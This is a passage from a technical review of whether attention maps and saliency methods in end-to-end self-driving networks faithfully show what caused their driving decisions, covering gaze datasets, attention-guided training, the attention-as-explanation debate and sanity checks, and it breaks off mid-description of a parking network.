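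Both averages measure agreement with annotators, who saw the scene but knew nothing about the network, so neither measures whether a reason is faithful. The annotators are also sometimes wrong. Hosseini Azad and colleagues show a scene labelled "turn right" where the right side has only snow, a pavement and a person.

### PDANet's results

Fu and colleagues report that PDANet improved F1 for behaviour interpretation on nu-AR by 10.8%. How good that is depends on the baseline, on which average they used, and on whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. Hosseini Azad and colleagues give these scores for three other networks on nu-AR:

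| Network from | Actions, overall F1 | Reasons, overall F1 | Reasons, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.777 | 0.396 | 0.216 |
| Feng and colleagues | 0.722 | 0.499 | 0.308 |
| Hosseini Azad and colleagues | 0.739 | 0.584 | 0.347 |

If the baseline was Feng and colleagues' overall score for reasons, a relative gain of 10.8% would put PDANet at about 0.55, and a gain of 10.8 points would put it at about 0.61. The newer network's 0.584 lies between the two. Hosseini Azad and colleagues don't settle which network scores higher, because they leave PDANet out of both this comparison and their longer one, which covers eight other networks on BDD-OIA. They mention that most recent models have no code available for reproducing results on nu-AR.

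The table also shows that the network with the best score for actions has the worst score for reasons, so improving one score doesn't necessarily improve the other.

Even a large gain in predicting reasons would not show that the attention was responsible. A predicted path contains information about what the car is about to do, which can itself make the annotators' reasons easier to guess. An experiment by Hosseini Azad and colleagues suggests how much this might help. They trained their network to predict only reasons and gave the part that predicts them a list of actions as an extra input. The overall F1 on BDD-OIA was 0.542 when another network predicted the actions and 0.607 when the actions came from the annotators. PDANet's path could also help by providing information about the action, whatever the attention does. A fair comparison would give the path directly to the layers that output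 the reasons and keep it out of the attention scores. If the gain remained, it wouldn't be evidence for path-steered attention.

Fu and colleagues also tested PDANet in closed loop on Town05 Long, a set of long routes through one of CARLA's simulated towns. The usual CARLA scores measure only the driving, and neither a safe run nor a crash shows whether the reasons the car displayed were right.

### The path itself goes unexplained

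If PDANet predicts the path before it applies attention, the attention weights can't have produced that path. They can at most explain the action label and the reasons, which come afterwards.

In the junction example, the map for the left turn is bright on the pedestrian. This may explain the label "stop or slow down" well, but it doesn't explain why the car planned to turn left. Perhaps the turn came from the navigation system, or the network misread a lane arrow, or it learned that most recorded drivers turned left at junctions like this one. Each of these leads to the same path, so each could produce the same map. It is more dangerous if the network predicts a straight path when the car is going to turn, because the weights then stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the pedestrian gets too little attention. The map may show those weights accurately, but it doesn't cover the earlier step where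 the mistake happened.

PlanT uses the opposite order, computing attention before the waypoints, so its attention weights could explain the path if they are faithful. But PlanT's attention is steered only by the route, which specifies which road to take but not maneuvers such as swinging wide around a delivery van.

PDANet's order of predicting the path before attending to road users is defensible, because drivers often settle on a manoeuvre first and then check whether it is safe. In a self-driving car the route normally comes from the navigation system, so people don't need an attention map to learn why the car is turning left. They need to know whether the car has taken account of a pedestrian before crossing that pedestrian's path, and the attention comes at the right time for that decision. An engineer can also see and replace the predicted path. Feeding in a different path and watching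 the attention weights, the action and the reasons would show whether the later steps respond as they should.

This defence works well for decisions about whether to go or give way on a route that somebody else has chosen. It works less well when the safety decision is part of the path, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or whether to pull out around a parked van. It also assumes that the action PDANet outputs has some control over the car. If a controller just follows the predicted path, the attention comes too late to affect the driving, and the reasons only describe what was already decided. If a designer let the network revise its path after the attention step, the map could help explain the revision, but not the original path.

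Fu and colleagues claim that PDANet is close to human cognition, which would give the defence some support. But the claim rests on qualitative results, which can show that the network's attention looks plausible to a person, not that the network reaches its decisions as drivers do. Records of where drivers look would allow a quantitative comparison, particularly in the second or two before a turn, when a driver who has already decided to go left should start checking the left-hand crossing.

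## Agreement with human drivers' gaze and judgement

An attention map can closely match a driver's gaze without showing what influenced the network's output. Fu and colleagues' claim that PDANet is close to human cognition appeals to the common intuition that a map deserves trust if it highlights the places where a good driver would look. Researchers can measure this resemblance with eye trackers, and some now train driving networks on gaze or on people's judgements about which objects matter.

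### Recording where drivers look

In *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict gaze using DR(eye)VE, a collection of six hours of driving on real roads. Eight people drove wearing eye-tracking glasses, and software transferred each gaze point to the picture from a camera on the car's roof. Each recording had only one driver, so there were only a handful of gaze points per frame. The dataset's makers therefore pooled the points over 25 frames, or one second, as *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* (2023) explains. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time, so the pooled points no longer fit the scene exactly. Palazzi and colleagues found several attention patterns that the drivers shared, but eight drivers, seven men and one woman according to *A Review of Driver Gaze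 Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023), are a narrow basis for claims about human drivers.

Most of the driving in DR(eye)VE was also uneventful. In *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) counted an average of one car and 0.04 pedestrians per frame, and they report that networks trained on the dataset tend to become detectors of the road's vanishing point. They add that drivers often glance at trees and buildings, and can keep track of a cyclist without looking at the cyclist.

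Xia and colleagues built their own dataset, BDD-A, to fix these problems. It has 1,232 clips of about ten seconds, each with a braking event in a busy area, and averages 4.4 cars and 0.25 pedestrians per frame. In a laboratory, 45 people with at least a year's driving experience watched the clips while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The researchers asked them to imagine being driving instructors in the passenger seat, and to press a key whenever a student driver needed a correction or warning. Later descriptions, including the one in *CoCAtt* (2021), wrongly say that the viewers imagined themselves driving. At least four people watched each clip. Averaging their gaze removes most stray glances and lets one map mark several objects.

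*CoCAtt* considers the viewers' gaze less credible because they had no car to control. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a scene where the recorded attention misses an oncoming vehicle, and objects more generally that gaze shows where people looked, not where they should have looked for safety. A further problem for top-down attention is that people's gaze depends on their task, and an instructor watching for danger has a different task from a driver following a route. A network steered by a turn command could therefore justifiably attend to different places than the instructors did.

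Xia and colleagues also collected laboratory gaze for clips from DR(eye)VE to compare it with the original driver's gaze. They showed both maps to 32 people online and asked which was more like where a good driver would look. The participants chose the laboratory map in 71% of 736 trials. This is good evidence that the laboratory maps mark sensible places. It also shows that the more plausible map of a human driver's gaze can be the less accurate one, because people usually rejected the map that recorded where the driver had looked.

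### Scoring the resemblance

Let qᵢ be the share of human gaze that falls on pixel i, and pᵢ the share of the network's map. The two most common scores are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + q₂ log(q₂/p₂) + … + qₙ log(qₙ/pₙ)

and the correlation coefficient,

CC = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²)

where p̄ and q̄ are the averages over all pixels. KL has the same form as Kim and colleagues' penalty D, and it has no upper limit. CC is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated maps.

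Here is an invented scene with only four areas, in which people look mostly at the road but also at a pedestrian:

| | Road ahead | Pedestrian | Left verge | Right verge | KL | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| Network A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Network B | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Both networks put very little attention on the pedestrian, but their correlation with human gaze is still high because they match it on the road. KL divergence is more sensitive to this error and more than doubles when the pedestrian's share of attention drops from 0.05 to 0.01.

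Real data have the same weakness. Xia and colleagues averaged all the human gaze maps in their training clips and used that one map as the prediction for every test frame. It had a CC of 0.46, compared with 0.59 for their best network. A fixed map can't explain why a car reacted to anything, yet its CC was more than three quarters of the network's. On frames where people's gaze differed most from its usual pattern, the average map scored 0.36 and the network scored 0.44.

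However, the network had learned to do more than attend to the centre of the road. People attended to 33% of all the pedestrians that an object detector found in the clips, but to 48% of those that the network attended to, so the network could partly tell which pedestrians mattered.

### Letting gaze choose the fine detail

A network that predicts gaze doesn't drive. One way to connect the two is to let the predicted gaze decide which parts of the image the driving network receives in high resolution. Xia, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention*, copied the human eye, which sees sharply only in a small central area called the fovea. Their network predicts the car's speed one second ahead:

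1. It shrinks the camera frame from 720 × 1280 pixels to 72 × 128.
2. A gaze predictor, trained beforehand on BDD-A and then frozen, computes a map on a grid of 9 by 16 cells from the small image.
3. The network picks two cells and cuts a sharp patch of 240 × 240 pixels around each from the original frame.
4. The planner combines the blurred frame with the two patches and outputs a speed.

The network can pick the two brightest cells or draw cells at random, with cell i having the probability

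pᵢ = qᵢ^(1/T) / (q₁^(1/T) + … + qₙ^(1/T))

where qᵢ is the predicted gaze. If T = 1 the choices follow the predicted gaze exactly, and a larger T spreads them more evenly.

| Choice of patches | Mean speed error (km/h) | Overlap between successive frames |
|---|---|---|
| No patches | 9.6 | |
| Random | 11.2 | |
| Centre of the frame | 9.4 | |
| Two brightest cells | 9.1 | 92% |
| Drawn from gaze, T = 0.5 | 8.6 | 55% |
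| Drawn from gaze, T = 1 | 8.5 | 32% |
| Drawn from gaze, T = 2 | 8.7 | 11% |

Gaze clearly helped, since patches in random places made the results worse overall. But the version with T = 2, which followed the predicted gaze least closely of the four gaze-based versions, had a lower error than the version that always took the brightest cells. Much of the improvement seems to come from looking at different places in turn. The improvement was larger in scenes where the driver had to react to pedestrians. All these tests were open-loop.

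The gaze map determines which parts of the frame the planner receives in sharp detail. The two patches cover at most an eighth of the frame, and the design guarantees that sharp detail from anywhere else didn't affect the speed. However, the planner also receives the blurred frame, so a pedestrian outside both patches may still have made the car slow down. The planner might also ignore a patch it receives, so the map doesn't show which details the network actually used.

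### Training the map to look right

Another method adds a penalty during training to adjust the network's own attention. One network in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* was trained this way to produce its clear attention maps. For every frame, the CARLA simulator supplied a mask of the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 or 40 metres. The penalty was the KL divergence between this mask and the network's attention weights, and it was weighted ten times as heavily as the error in the driving action. The masks were based on the researchers' assumptions about what an ordinary driver attends to, not on recorded gaze.

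The masks are also the same for every route command. At a junction, the penalty pushes the network towards the same attention map for left and right turns, so such training can make attention less top-down while making it look more like a careful driver's.

The penalty applies only to the last of four attention layers, and only to the average over that layer's heads. By that point the earlier layers have already mixed the patches' vectors, and in a standard transformer each vector also bypasses the attention step through a shortcut. Suppose a network has learned to brake at a crossing because the recordings always showed a bus shelter there. A faithful map would be bright on the shelter, and an engineer would notice the problem. The penalty pushes attention away from the shelter, because shelters aren't in the mask. The network may then stop using the shelter, or may keep using it by another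 path. The map would look equally good in both cases, so the engineer couldn't tell from it whether the problem remained.

Similarity to human attention measures only how plausible an attention map is. A faithful map of a badly trained network should look strange. Training that penalises strange maps makes them less useful for finding the network's faults, unless it also removes those faults.

One reply is that the network trained with masks also drove better, which a purely cosmetic change to the attention map would not have achieved. With 14 hours of training data, it completed 79% of its test drives in an unfamiliar CARLA town, compared with 41% without masks. With 55 hours of data and harder routes, completion was 73% against 70%, which is within the variation between runs. But the driving score rose from 36 to 58, and the infraction score, where 1 means no infractions, rose from 0.51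 to 0.70.

These results show that training with the masks helped the network, but not that it helped through the attention weights displayed in the map. The masks mark the position of every nearby car and pedestrian, information that the recorded driving actions lack, and this could improve the image layers regardless of how the attention works afterwards. A useful control would train the network to reproduce the masks at a separate output, without using them to train its attention. If driving improved as much, the improvement would not be evidence that the map explains the network's decisions.

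A comparison in *Guiding Attention* suggests that making maps faithful by design may worsen driving. One version of the network received camera images multiplied by a predicted mask, which blacked out everything outside the mask and kept it from affecting the action. This version completed 66% of its drives, 13 percentage points fewer than the network with the training penalty. The better network may have benefited from parts of the scene that its map left dark. However, the predicted masks also contained errors, and the results varied by about ten points between runs.

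### Gaze with reasons attached

A gaze map can show that a driver looked at a cyclist, but not why. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) built the W3DA dataset in *Where, What, Why* to add the reasons. It has 69,980 images, divided about equally between ordinary driving, critical situations and accidents. The first two groups come from DR(eye)VE, BDD-A and another 28 drivers. The accident images come from *DADA-2000* (2019), for which 20 volunteers watched crash videos in a laboratory. Zhou and colleagues kept mainly the moments when attention shifted, because long stretches of watching the road ahead add little.

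Zhou and colleagues generated the reasons with a language model, Qwen-VL-Max, rather than collecting them from the drivers or viewers. They gave the model each image with the less-watched areas greyed out, along with facts such as the weather and what the car was doing. The model counted the attended regions, named what was in each and proposed why somebody had looked there. Human experts then corrected its answers. A typical reason is 24 words long. The reasons may well be sensible, but they are guesses about why someone else looked at a region.

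Zhou and colleagues trained a network called LLada to produce the map, the names and the reasons together. A language model writes the text, and a decoder draws the map from the model's vector for one special token. Training them together may keep the text and the map consistent. However, LLada doesn't control a car, so its reasons are about human gaze, and there is no driving decision for them to be faithful to.

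*FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) brings this kind of judgement into a vision-language-action model. When a scene contains an object that needs attention, the planner describes the object, points to one of 2,040 image patches, states a plan such as slowing down and going straight, and then writes eight waypoints for the next four seconds. The chosen patch's vector becomes part of the input for all later output, so the choice could affect the path.

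The human judgement in FocusDrive comes from one annotator, who marked the important object in 13.1% of the training scenes. Risk formulas and a language model first proposed candidates. The language model had access to the path that the car later took, so the annotator's judgement draws partly on hindsight. Vehicles make up 84% of the marked objects, pedestrians 3% and bicycles 0.1%.

Liu and colleagues tested FocusDrive on NAVSIM, which scores a proposed path for collisions, road rules, comfort and progress in recorded scenes where other road users don't react. FocusDrive scored 91.1 out of 100, and a version that reasoned only in words scored 90.2. Before a final stage of reinforcement learning, FocusDrive scored 88.9 and the words-only version scored 87.6. More than half of that 1.3-point gain remained when FocusDrive gave the object's position as text coordinates (88.3). It scored 88.6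 when it pointed to a patch without passing on the patch's visual content. Liu and colleagues report no margins of error, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

The final stage of training rewards only the quality of the path, so a planner that points to the wrong object but drives well still gets the full reward, although a second term keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. Liu and colleagues compare only separately trained versions of the planner. Making one trained planner point to a different patch in the same scene would test more directly whether its plan depends on where it points.

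The gaze results don't settle this either, because they come from a separate network trained to predict gaze. That network's CC on W3DA was 0.64 for ordinary driving, 0.67 for critical situations and 0.52 for accidents. LLada scored 0.58, 0.58 and 0.40 in the same comparison. Both agreed least with human gaze in accidents, which matter most for premise 4. Part of the drop may come from the data, since people watching a crash may agree less about where to look.

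### Clearer maps and fewer infractions

In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) make the stronger claim that better interpretability "correlates with reducing infractions". They judge a map by whether it covers the objects people consider relevant, and don't use gaze.

They started from TCP, an existing network that drives from a single front camera, and added a penalty on its feature maps, which are the grids of numbers that its image layers compute. For feature map l, the training program applies softmax over all cells and multiplies the result by the map's average activation relative to the most active map. Call the value at cell i sₗ(i). The penalty is

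L = −Σᵢ max(s₁(i), s₂(i), …, sₘ(i))

where m is the number of feature maps. If two equally active maps each concentrate on the same cell, the sum is 1. If they concentrate on different cells, it is 2, and if both spread evenly over the image, it is 1 again. Training therefore favours maps that are each sparse and that differ from one another.

To score interpretability, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn used a method called EigenCAM to combine the feature maps into one heat map, and cut it off at a threshold to get a highlighted area S. They compared S with the area B inside boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights:

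- ground truth coverage is the share of B that S covers;
- saliency coverage is the share of S that lies inside B;
- intersection over union is the overlap divided by the total area of S and B together.

Across four simulated towns, ground truth coverage rose from 0.06–0.09 to 0.27–0.33, while the other two scores stayed at 0.01 or 0.02. If S covers more than three times as much of the objects while the same small share of S lies on them, S must have grown by roughly the same factor (the published values are rounded averages). A heat map that highlighted the whole image would have perfect ground truth coverage. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's supplement is also consistent with a larger S, since the overlap with the road surface rose from about 0.02 to 0.30–0.41. Each feature map may have become sparser, but the combined heat map probably became larger. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn answer that the network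 relies on useful features outside the boxes, which may be true, but these scores can't confirm it.

The driving did improve. On one set of CARLA routes, the driving score rose from 53 to 62 and red-light infractions fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre. Stop-sign infractions rose from 0.09 to 0.14, which Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute to the new network's higher speed. On the public CARLA leaderboard, the driving score rose from 59 to 71, but collisions with vehicles also rose, from 0.11 to 0.14 per kilometre.

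However, the correlation is based on comparing a network trained with the penalty to one trained without it. The penalty changed the features, which could have improved the driving and altered the heat maps separately. EigenCAM also computes its map from the image features alone, so the map would be the same even if the later layers ignored half of those features when deciding how to steer or brake.

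The results for pedestrians give reason to doubt that these maps are faithful. In the two towns used for the first set of routes, the original network's heat maps covered at most 2% of the pedestrian area, while the new network's covered 45% and 59%. Both networks had 0.00 collisions with pedestrians per kilometre. Unless pedestrians rarely got in the way, the original network was avoiding people whom its heat maps barely covered.

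Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also correlated the total brightness of the heat map with the steering. The new network's correlations were +0.12 and +0.19 for its two steering outputs, and the original's were −0.22 and −0.06. The sign of a steering value gives its direction, so a positive correlation means only that the map tends to be brighter when the car steers to one side. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn nevertheless take the change of sign as evidence that the new network attends to relevant cues. For the first output, the original network's correlation was the stronger one, contrary to the paper's claim of a threefold gain in explained variance.

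A better test was possible, because the supplement gives driving scores for six strengths of the penalty. The scores range from 43 to 60 without a steady trend, and only two exceed the original network's 53. Scoring the heat maps at all six strengths would show whether better coverage goes with fewer infractions, or whether the match in the one published pair of networks was a coincidence. Even if the correlation were strong, a safety assessor would have little use for the maps on routes where infractions had already been counted. The maps would add to a safety case only if they helped to predict mistakes on untested routes.

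## Whether attention weights show what caused the output

Premise 1 of the safety argument is that the items an attention map marks are the ones that caused the output. The arithmetic of attention does not guarantee this, and a two-item example shows why.

### A two-item example

Suppose a network attends to two items with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Each item's vector is a single number, 0.1 for the first and 5 for the second, so the output is

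y = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59

On an attention map, the first item would be nine times as bright as the second. But setting the first item's value to zero lowers the output by 0.09, while setting the second's to zero lowers it by 0.50. The second item contributes over five times as much because an item's contribution is its weight times its value, and the second item's value is fifty times the first's.

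If an item is deleted completely, softmax gives all the weight to the one that remains. Deleting the first item raises the output by 4.41, to 5, while deleting the second lowers it by 0.49, to 0.1. By this measure the first item matters nine times as much as the second, which reverses the order.

Deletion seems to vindicate the weights here, but only because there are two items. In general, deleting item i changes the output by

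αᵢ(y − xᵢ) / (1 − αᵢ)

so an item has no effect if its value happens to equal the output. Take three items with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and values of 1, 0 and 2. The output is 1. Deleting the first item, which has the most weight, leaves it at 1, while deleting either of the others changes it by a third.

A large weight therefore doesn't imply a large influence, and an item's influence depends on what "removing" it means. Setting the item's value to zero measures how much its content added to the sum. Deleting the item shows what the network would have computed without it, which is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know about a pedestrian. A third option is to replace the item with an average. *VLG-Drive* (2026) did this in a driving planner and found that the planner's path depended on a small set of cells along the route. Anyone who reports that attention does or doesn't match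 influence has to say which kind of removal they used.

### Bright patches with little content

Large weights on tiny values also occur in real networks. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In seven of them, a few image patches, known as attention sinks, received between 24% and 81% of the attention within the image in the most affected layer, regardless of the question. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as a sink if it received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention and lay outside the object the question was about.

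They then changed the vectors that attract attention to the sinks, without changing the values the sinks pass on. In four of the models, the freed attention went to a sink in the text of the prompt, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. But the maps changed a great deal. The brightest patch almost never fell on the object in question before the edit, but it fell there in 16% to 72% of images afterwards, depending on the model. *VisiPruner* (2025) found that sinks have unusually small value vectors, like the first item in the example. The text sinks that absorb the freed attention also carry little content, so the output hardly changes.

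The three Gemma-4 models are an exception. Their sinks have values of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers, so the bright patches do matter in these models. A viewer can't tell the two cases apart from the attention map alone.

This matters for driving because newer driving models build on vision-language models. Alpamayo-R1, for example, uses Qwen3-VL, according to *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026), and Qwen3-VL is one of the families with sinks. The same paper found that artificially raising or lowering attention in the part of Alpamayo-R1 that computes the path shifted the path steadily, so attention there has some effect. Zhang and colleagues didn't test driving models, and the smallest Qwen3-VL model had only weak sinks, so each driving model would need to be checked separately.

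### The debate over text classifiers

Researchers in language processing had been arguing about what attention explains since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agreed with other measures of each word's importance and whether different weights led to a different output, as both should be true if attention explains the output. Their networks classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence followed from another.

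The first test ranked words by attention weight, by gradient (how fast the output changes when the word's representation changes slightly), and by how much deleting the word changes the output. It compared the attention ranking with the other two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across datasets, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion. Gradients and deletion mostly agreed with each other more closely than with attention.

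For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept each trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the network's attention was on the word "waste". They found weights that moved it to "was", and the network rated the review just as negative.

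Different attention weights can produce the same output. If three items have values of 1, 2 and 3, putting all the weight on the middle one gives an output of 2, and so does dividing the weight equally between the other two. The search for such alternative weights failed mainly where a few words were decisive. For example, when the network had inferred from a patient's records that the patient had diabetes, moving the attention elsewhere changed the output.

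Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results of the first test but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, so no trained network had produced them. Also, finding another weighting that gives the same answer shows only that the network's own weighting isn't the only possible explanation, not that it is a false one.

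They also checked whether the networks needed attention at all. On two sets of news texts, forcing all the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so there was little for the weights to explain. (A similar check would be useful in driving papers, where researchers usually remove the whole attention module instead of fixing its weights.)

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to imitate the original's outputs while attending to different words. This worked, although the differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, one imitator's attention was very different from the original's, but its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its weights were less useful when Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to guide a simpler network that processed every word separately. That network had an F1 of 0.905 with the original's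 weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. On records of patients with anaemia, however, the imitator's weights worked as well as the original's.

This is good evidence that trained attention weights aren't arbitrary. It is weaker evidence for premise 1. It shows that the weights pick out words useful for the task, but those words may not have affected the original network's output. Similarly, a driving network could put large weights on pedestrians, and those weights could help another network drive, even if the first network's later layers made little use of them.

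How much the attention weights can change without changing the output may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train imitators with different attention weights for question answering and sentence inference. Wiegreffe and Pinter had pointed out that a model reduces a film review of about 179 words to a single number, which leaves many ways to reach the same result. Kim and Canny's network computes one steering value from 200 cells, so its weights might be similarly free to change. A planner that outputs many waypoints probably allows less change.

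### A matter of degree

The argument from imitators assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out. On that assumption, two models with matching outputs and different attention maps couldn't both have faithful maps. The assumption is doubtful for driving. One network might stop because it detects a red light, and another because the car ahead has stopped. They would usually do the same thing in ordinary traffic, but the correct map for each would be different.

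Heat maps also assume that each part of the input contributes independently. Suppose two pedestrians are on a crossing. If an experimenter deletes either one, the car still stops for the other, so this deletion test gives both an importance of zero. A map that is bright on both pedestrians would fail the test, even though it marks the right people. Deleting groups of road users together would avoid the problem, but the number of possible groups doubles with each road user added.

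Jacovi and Goldberg prefer a graded standard because an explanation simplifies the model and will always be wrong somewhere. For a driving network, this could mean accepting attention maps on straight single-lane roads and rejecting them at junctions. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a model just because its designers call it inherently interpretable. People have often described attention this way.

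### Mixing across layers

Information mixes between positions, which already made PlanT's weights harder to interpret, and this can also lead readers to attribute a weight to the wrong thing. By the last layer, the vector at a pedestrian's position in the image may contain mostly information about something else.

Suppose that after the first layer, the vector at the pedestrian's cell is 30% pedestrian and 70% traffic light, while the vector at the traffic light's cell is still entirely traffic light. The last layer gives these cells weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A map of the last layer is four times as bright on the pedestrian as on the traffic light, but the pedestrian's share of the result is only 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The traffic light's share is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76.

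Jain and Wallace suspected that mixing caused their results. In their main networks, each word's vector could contain information from every other word in the text. When they used a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention step, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

Attention rollout is meant to correct for mixing. It multiplies the tables of weights from successive layers and accounts for the shortcut around each attention step. In the example above, it would give the correct shares of 0.24 and 0.76. But rollout uses only the weights, so a heavily weighted vector can get a large share even if it is nearly empty. Rollout also leaves out the layers between the attention steps, which can strengthen or suppress parts of each vector.

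Lusvarghi and Gozalvez checked three ways of merging PlanT 2.0's attention weights against the effect of deleting each object. Using the last layer alone identified the fewest influential objects and produced the most false alarms, as one would expect if mixing is a problem. Rollout, which corrects for mixing, was not consistently better than adding up the weights from all layers, so this correction doesn't fix the maps.

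Studies of other vision transformers report similar results. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that rollout, last-layer attention and a gradient-based map got clearly different faithfulness scores on the same network. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 explanation methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable for every family of vision transformer. It also found that one common way of scoring faithfulness gave results indistinguishable from noise, so some published comparisons between maps may mean very little.

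*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) suggests that in modern planners with many components, internal attention may no longer correspond to places in the image. The paper argues this without measuring it, but the argument is reason enough to check whether the correspondence holds. Researchers still often assume it does. *Latent-WAM* (2026), for instance, presents maps that are bright on lane markings and drivable areas as confirmation that its driving model has learned to focus on what it needs.

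### Maps that ignore what the network learned

A map can look right even if it has nothing to do with what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this and applied them to image classifiers. Most of the maps were gradient-based, meaning they colour each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would change the output.

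1. Replace the network's trained parameters with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards, and see whether the map changes.
2. Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised the wrong labels, and compare its maps with those of a properly trained network.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. An outline of a bird seems to explain why a network answered "bird", just as an outline of a parked car could seem to explain why a driving network steered around it.

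With two other gradient-based methods, the outline of the bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, but the positive and negative values within it no longer matched the original map. Someone checking these maps by eye would probably have thought little had changed.

A map that passes the tests isn't necessarily faithful, since it can depend on the network's parameters and still mark the wrong things. Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images, and that guided backpropagation passes when each image contains several objects and only one of them determines the label. Road scenes are more like those images than like photographs of a single object.

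The tests also apply to transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the parameters of its transformer, which was designed to be interpretable, substantially changed the maps.

The first test reveals a problem with attention maps in driving networks like Kim and Canny's. These networks compute their attention weights before the final layers that produce the steering, so the weights for a given frame don't depend on those layers. If an engineer replaced only the final layers' parameters with random numbers, the car would steer at random, but the attention map for that frame would be the same. The map may still describe the attention step correctly, but it can't explain what the final layers do with the result.

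### Equally accurate models that disagree

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same text classifier eight times from different random starting points. On some of the data, attention varied considerably between these networks even though nobody had tried to make it vary. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of disagreement in driving, but they studied feature attributions (importance scores that a separate method computes for each input) instead of attention weights.

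Spieker and colleagues trained 100 boosted-tree models, which combine many small decision trees, and 116 graph networks, which are neural networks that process objects and the relations between them. They used 2,131 scenes from nuScenes in which annotators had marked the objects relevant to the driver's decision. Each model predicted what the car did from a description of the objects' relative positions and movements, in terms such as "close" or "far". The researchers kept every model whose score was at least 95% of the best score for its type. This left all 100 boosted-tree models and 32 of the graph networks.

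They then ranked about 40 features by importance for each model and used Kendall's W to measure how much the rankings agreed. W is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

| Models | W, all predictions | W, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 boosted-tree models | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 32 graph networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Thirty-two random rankings would have an average W of about 0.03, so the graph networks agreed only slightly more than chance. The higher W for correct predictions may not mean much, because not every network was correct in every scene, and W tends to be larger when there are fewer rankings. The networks agreed much more on which few features mattered most. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most influential features, though for the graph networks it fell as more features were included.

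Spieker and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem, since a scene may contain several good reasons for the same action. That probably explains part of the ambiguity, but the choice of model seems to matter too, because the gap between the two types of model is large.

The disagreement doesn't show that any explanation is unfaithful, because equally accurate models may rely on different features. It does complicate safety assessment, though. When a manufacturer retrains a network, the new version can be as accurate as the old one while relying on different features. If attention maps behave like these attributions, an assessor who has checked one version's maps can't assume the findings hold for the next.

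### Training attention to follow the controls

Some researchers accept that attention may be unfaithful and use it for something else. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares driving models that have the same architecture and training data but were trained with different rewards. It finds that the rewards affect what the models attend to, and proposes using attention to check whether a reward has taught a model to monitor the right things. This use seems reasonable, but it doesn't support premise 1 and isn't meant to.

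A more ambitious approach is to train the attention weights to match the influence they are supposed to show. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention*, did this for a network that parks a car in the CARLA simulator. It works as follows:

1. The network combines images from six cameras into a grid of features that represents the surroundings from above, and adds the car's state and the position of the target parking space.
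2. An attention module computes a map A, with one number for each cell, and multiplies the cell's features by that number.
3. Later layers compute the steering, throttle and brake commands.
4. During training, the program also computes the gradient of these commands with respect to the features. Call this G. It adds the penalty |A₁ − G₁| + |A₂ − G₂| + … + |Aₙ − Gₙ|, which is smallest when the map matches the gradient.

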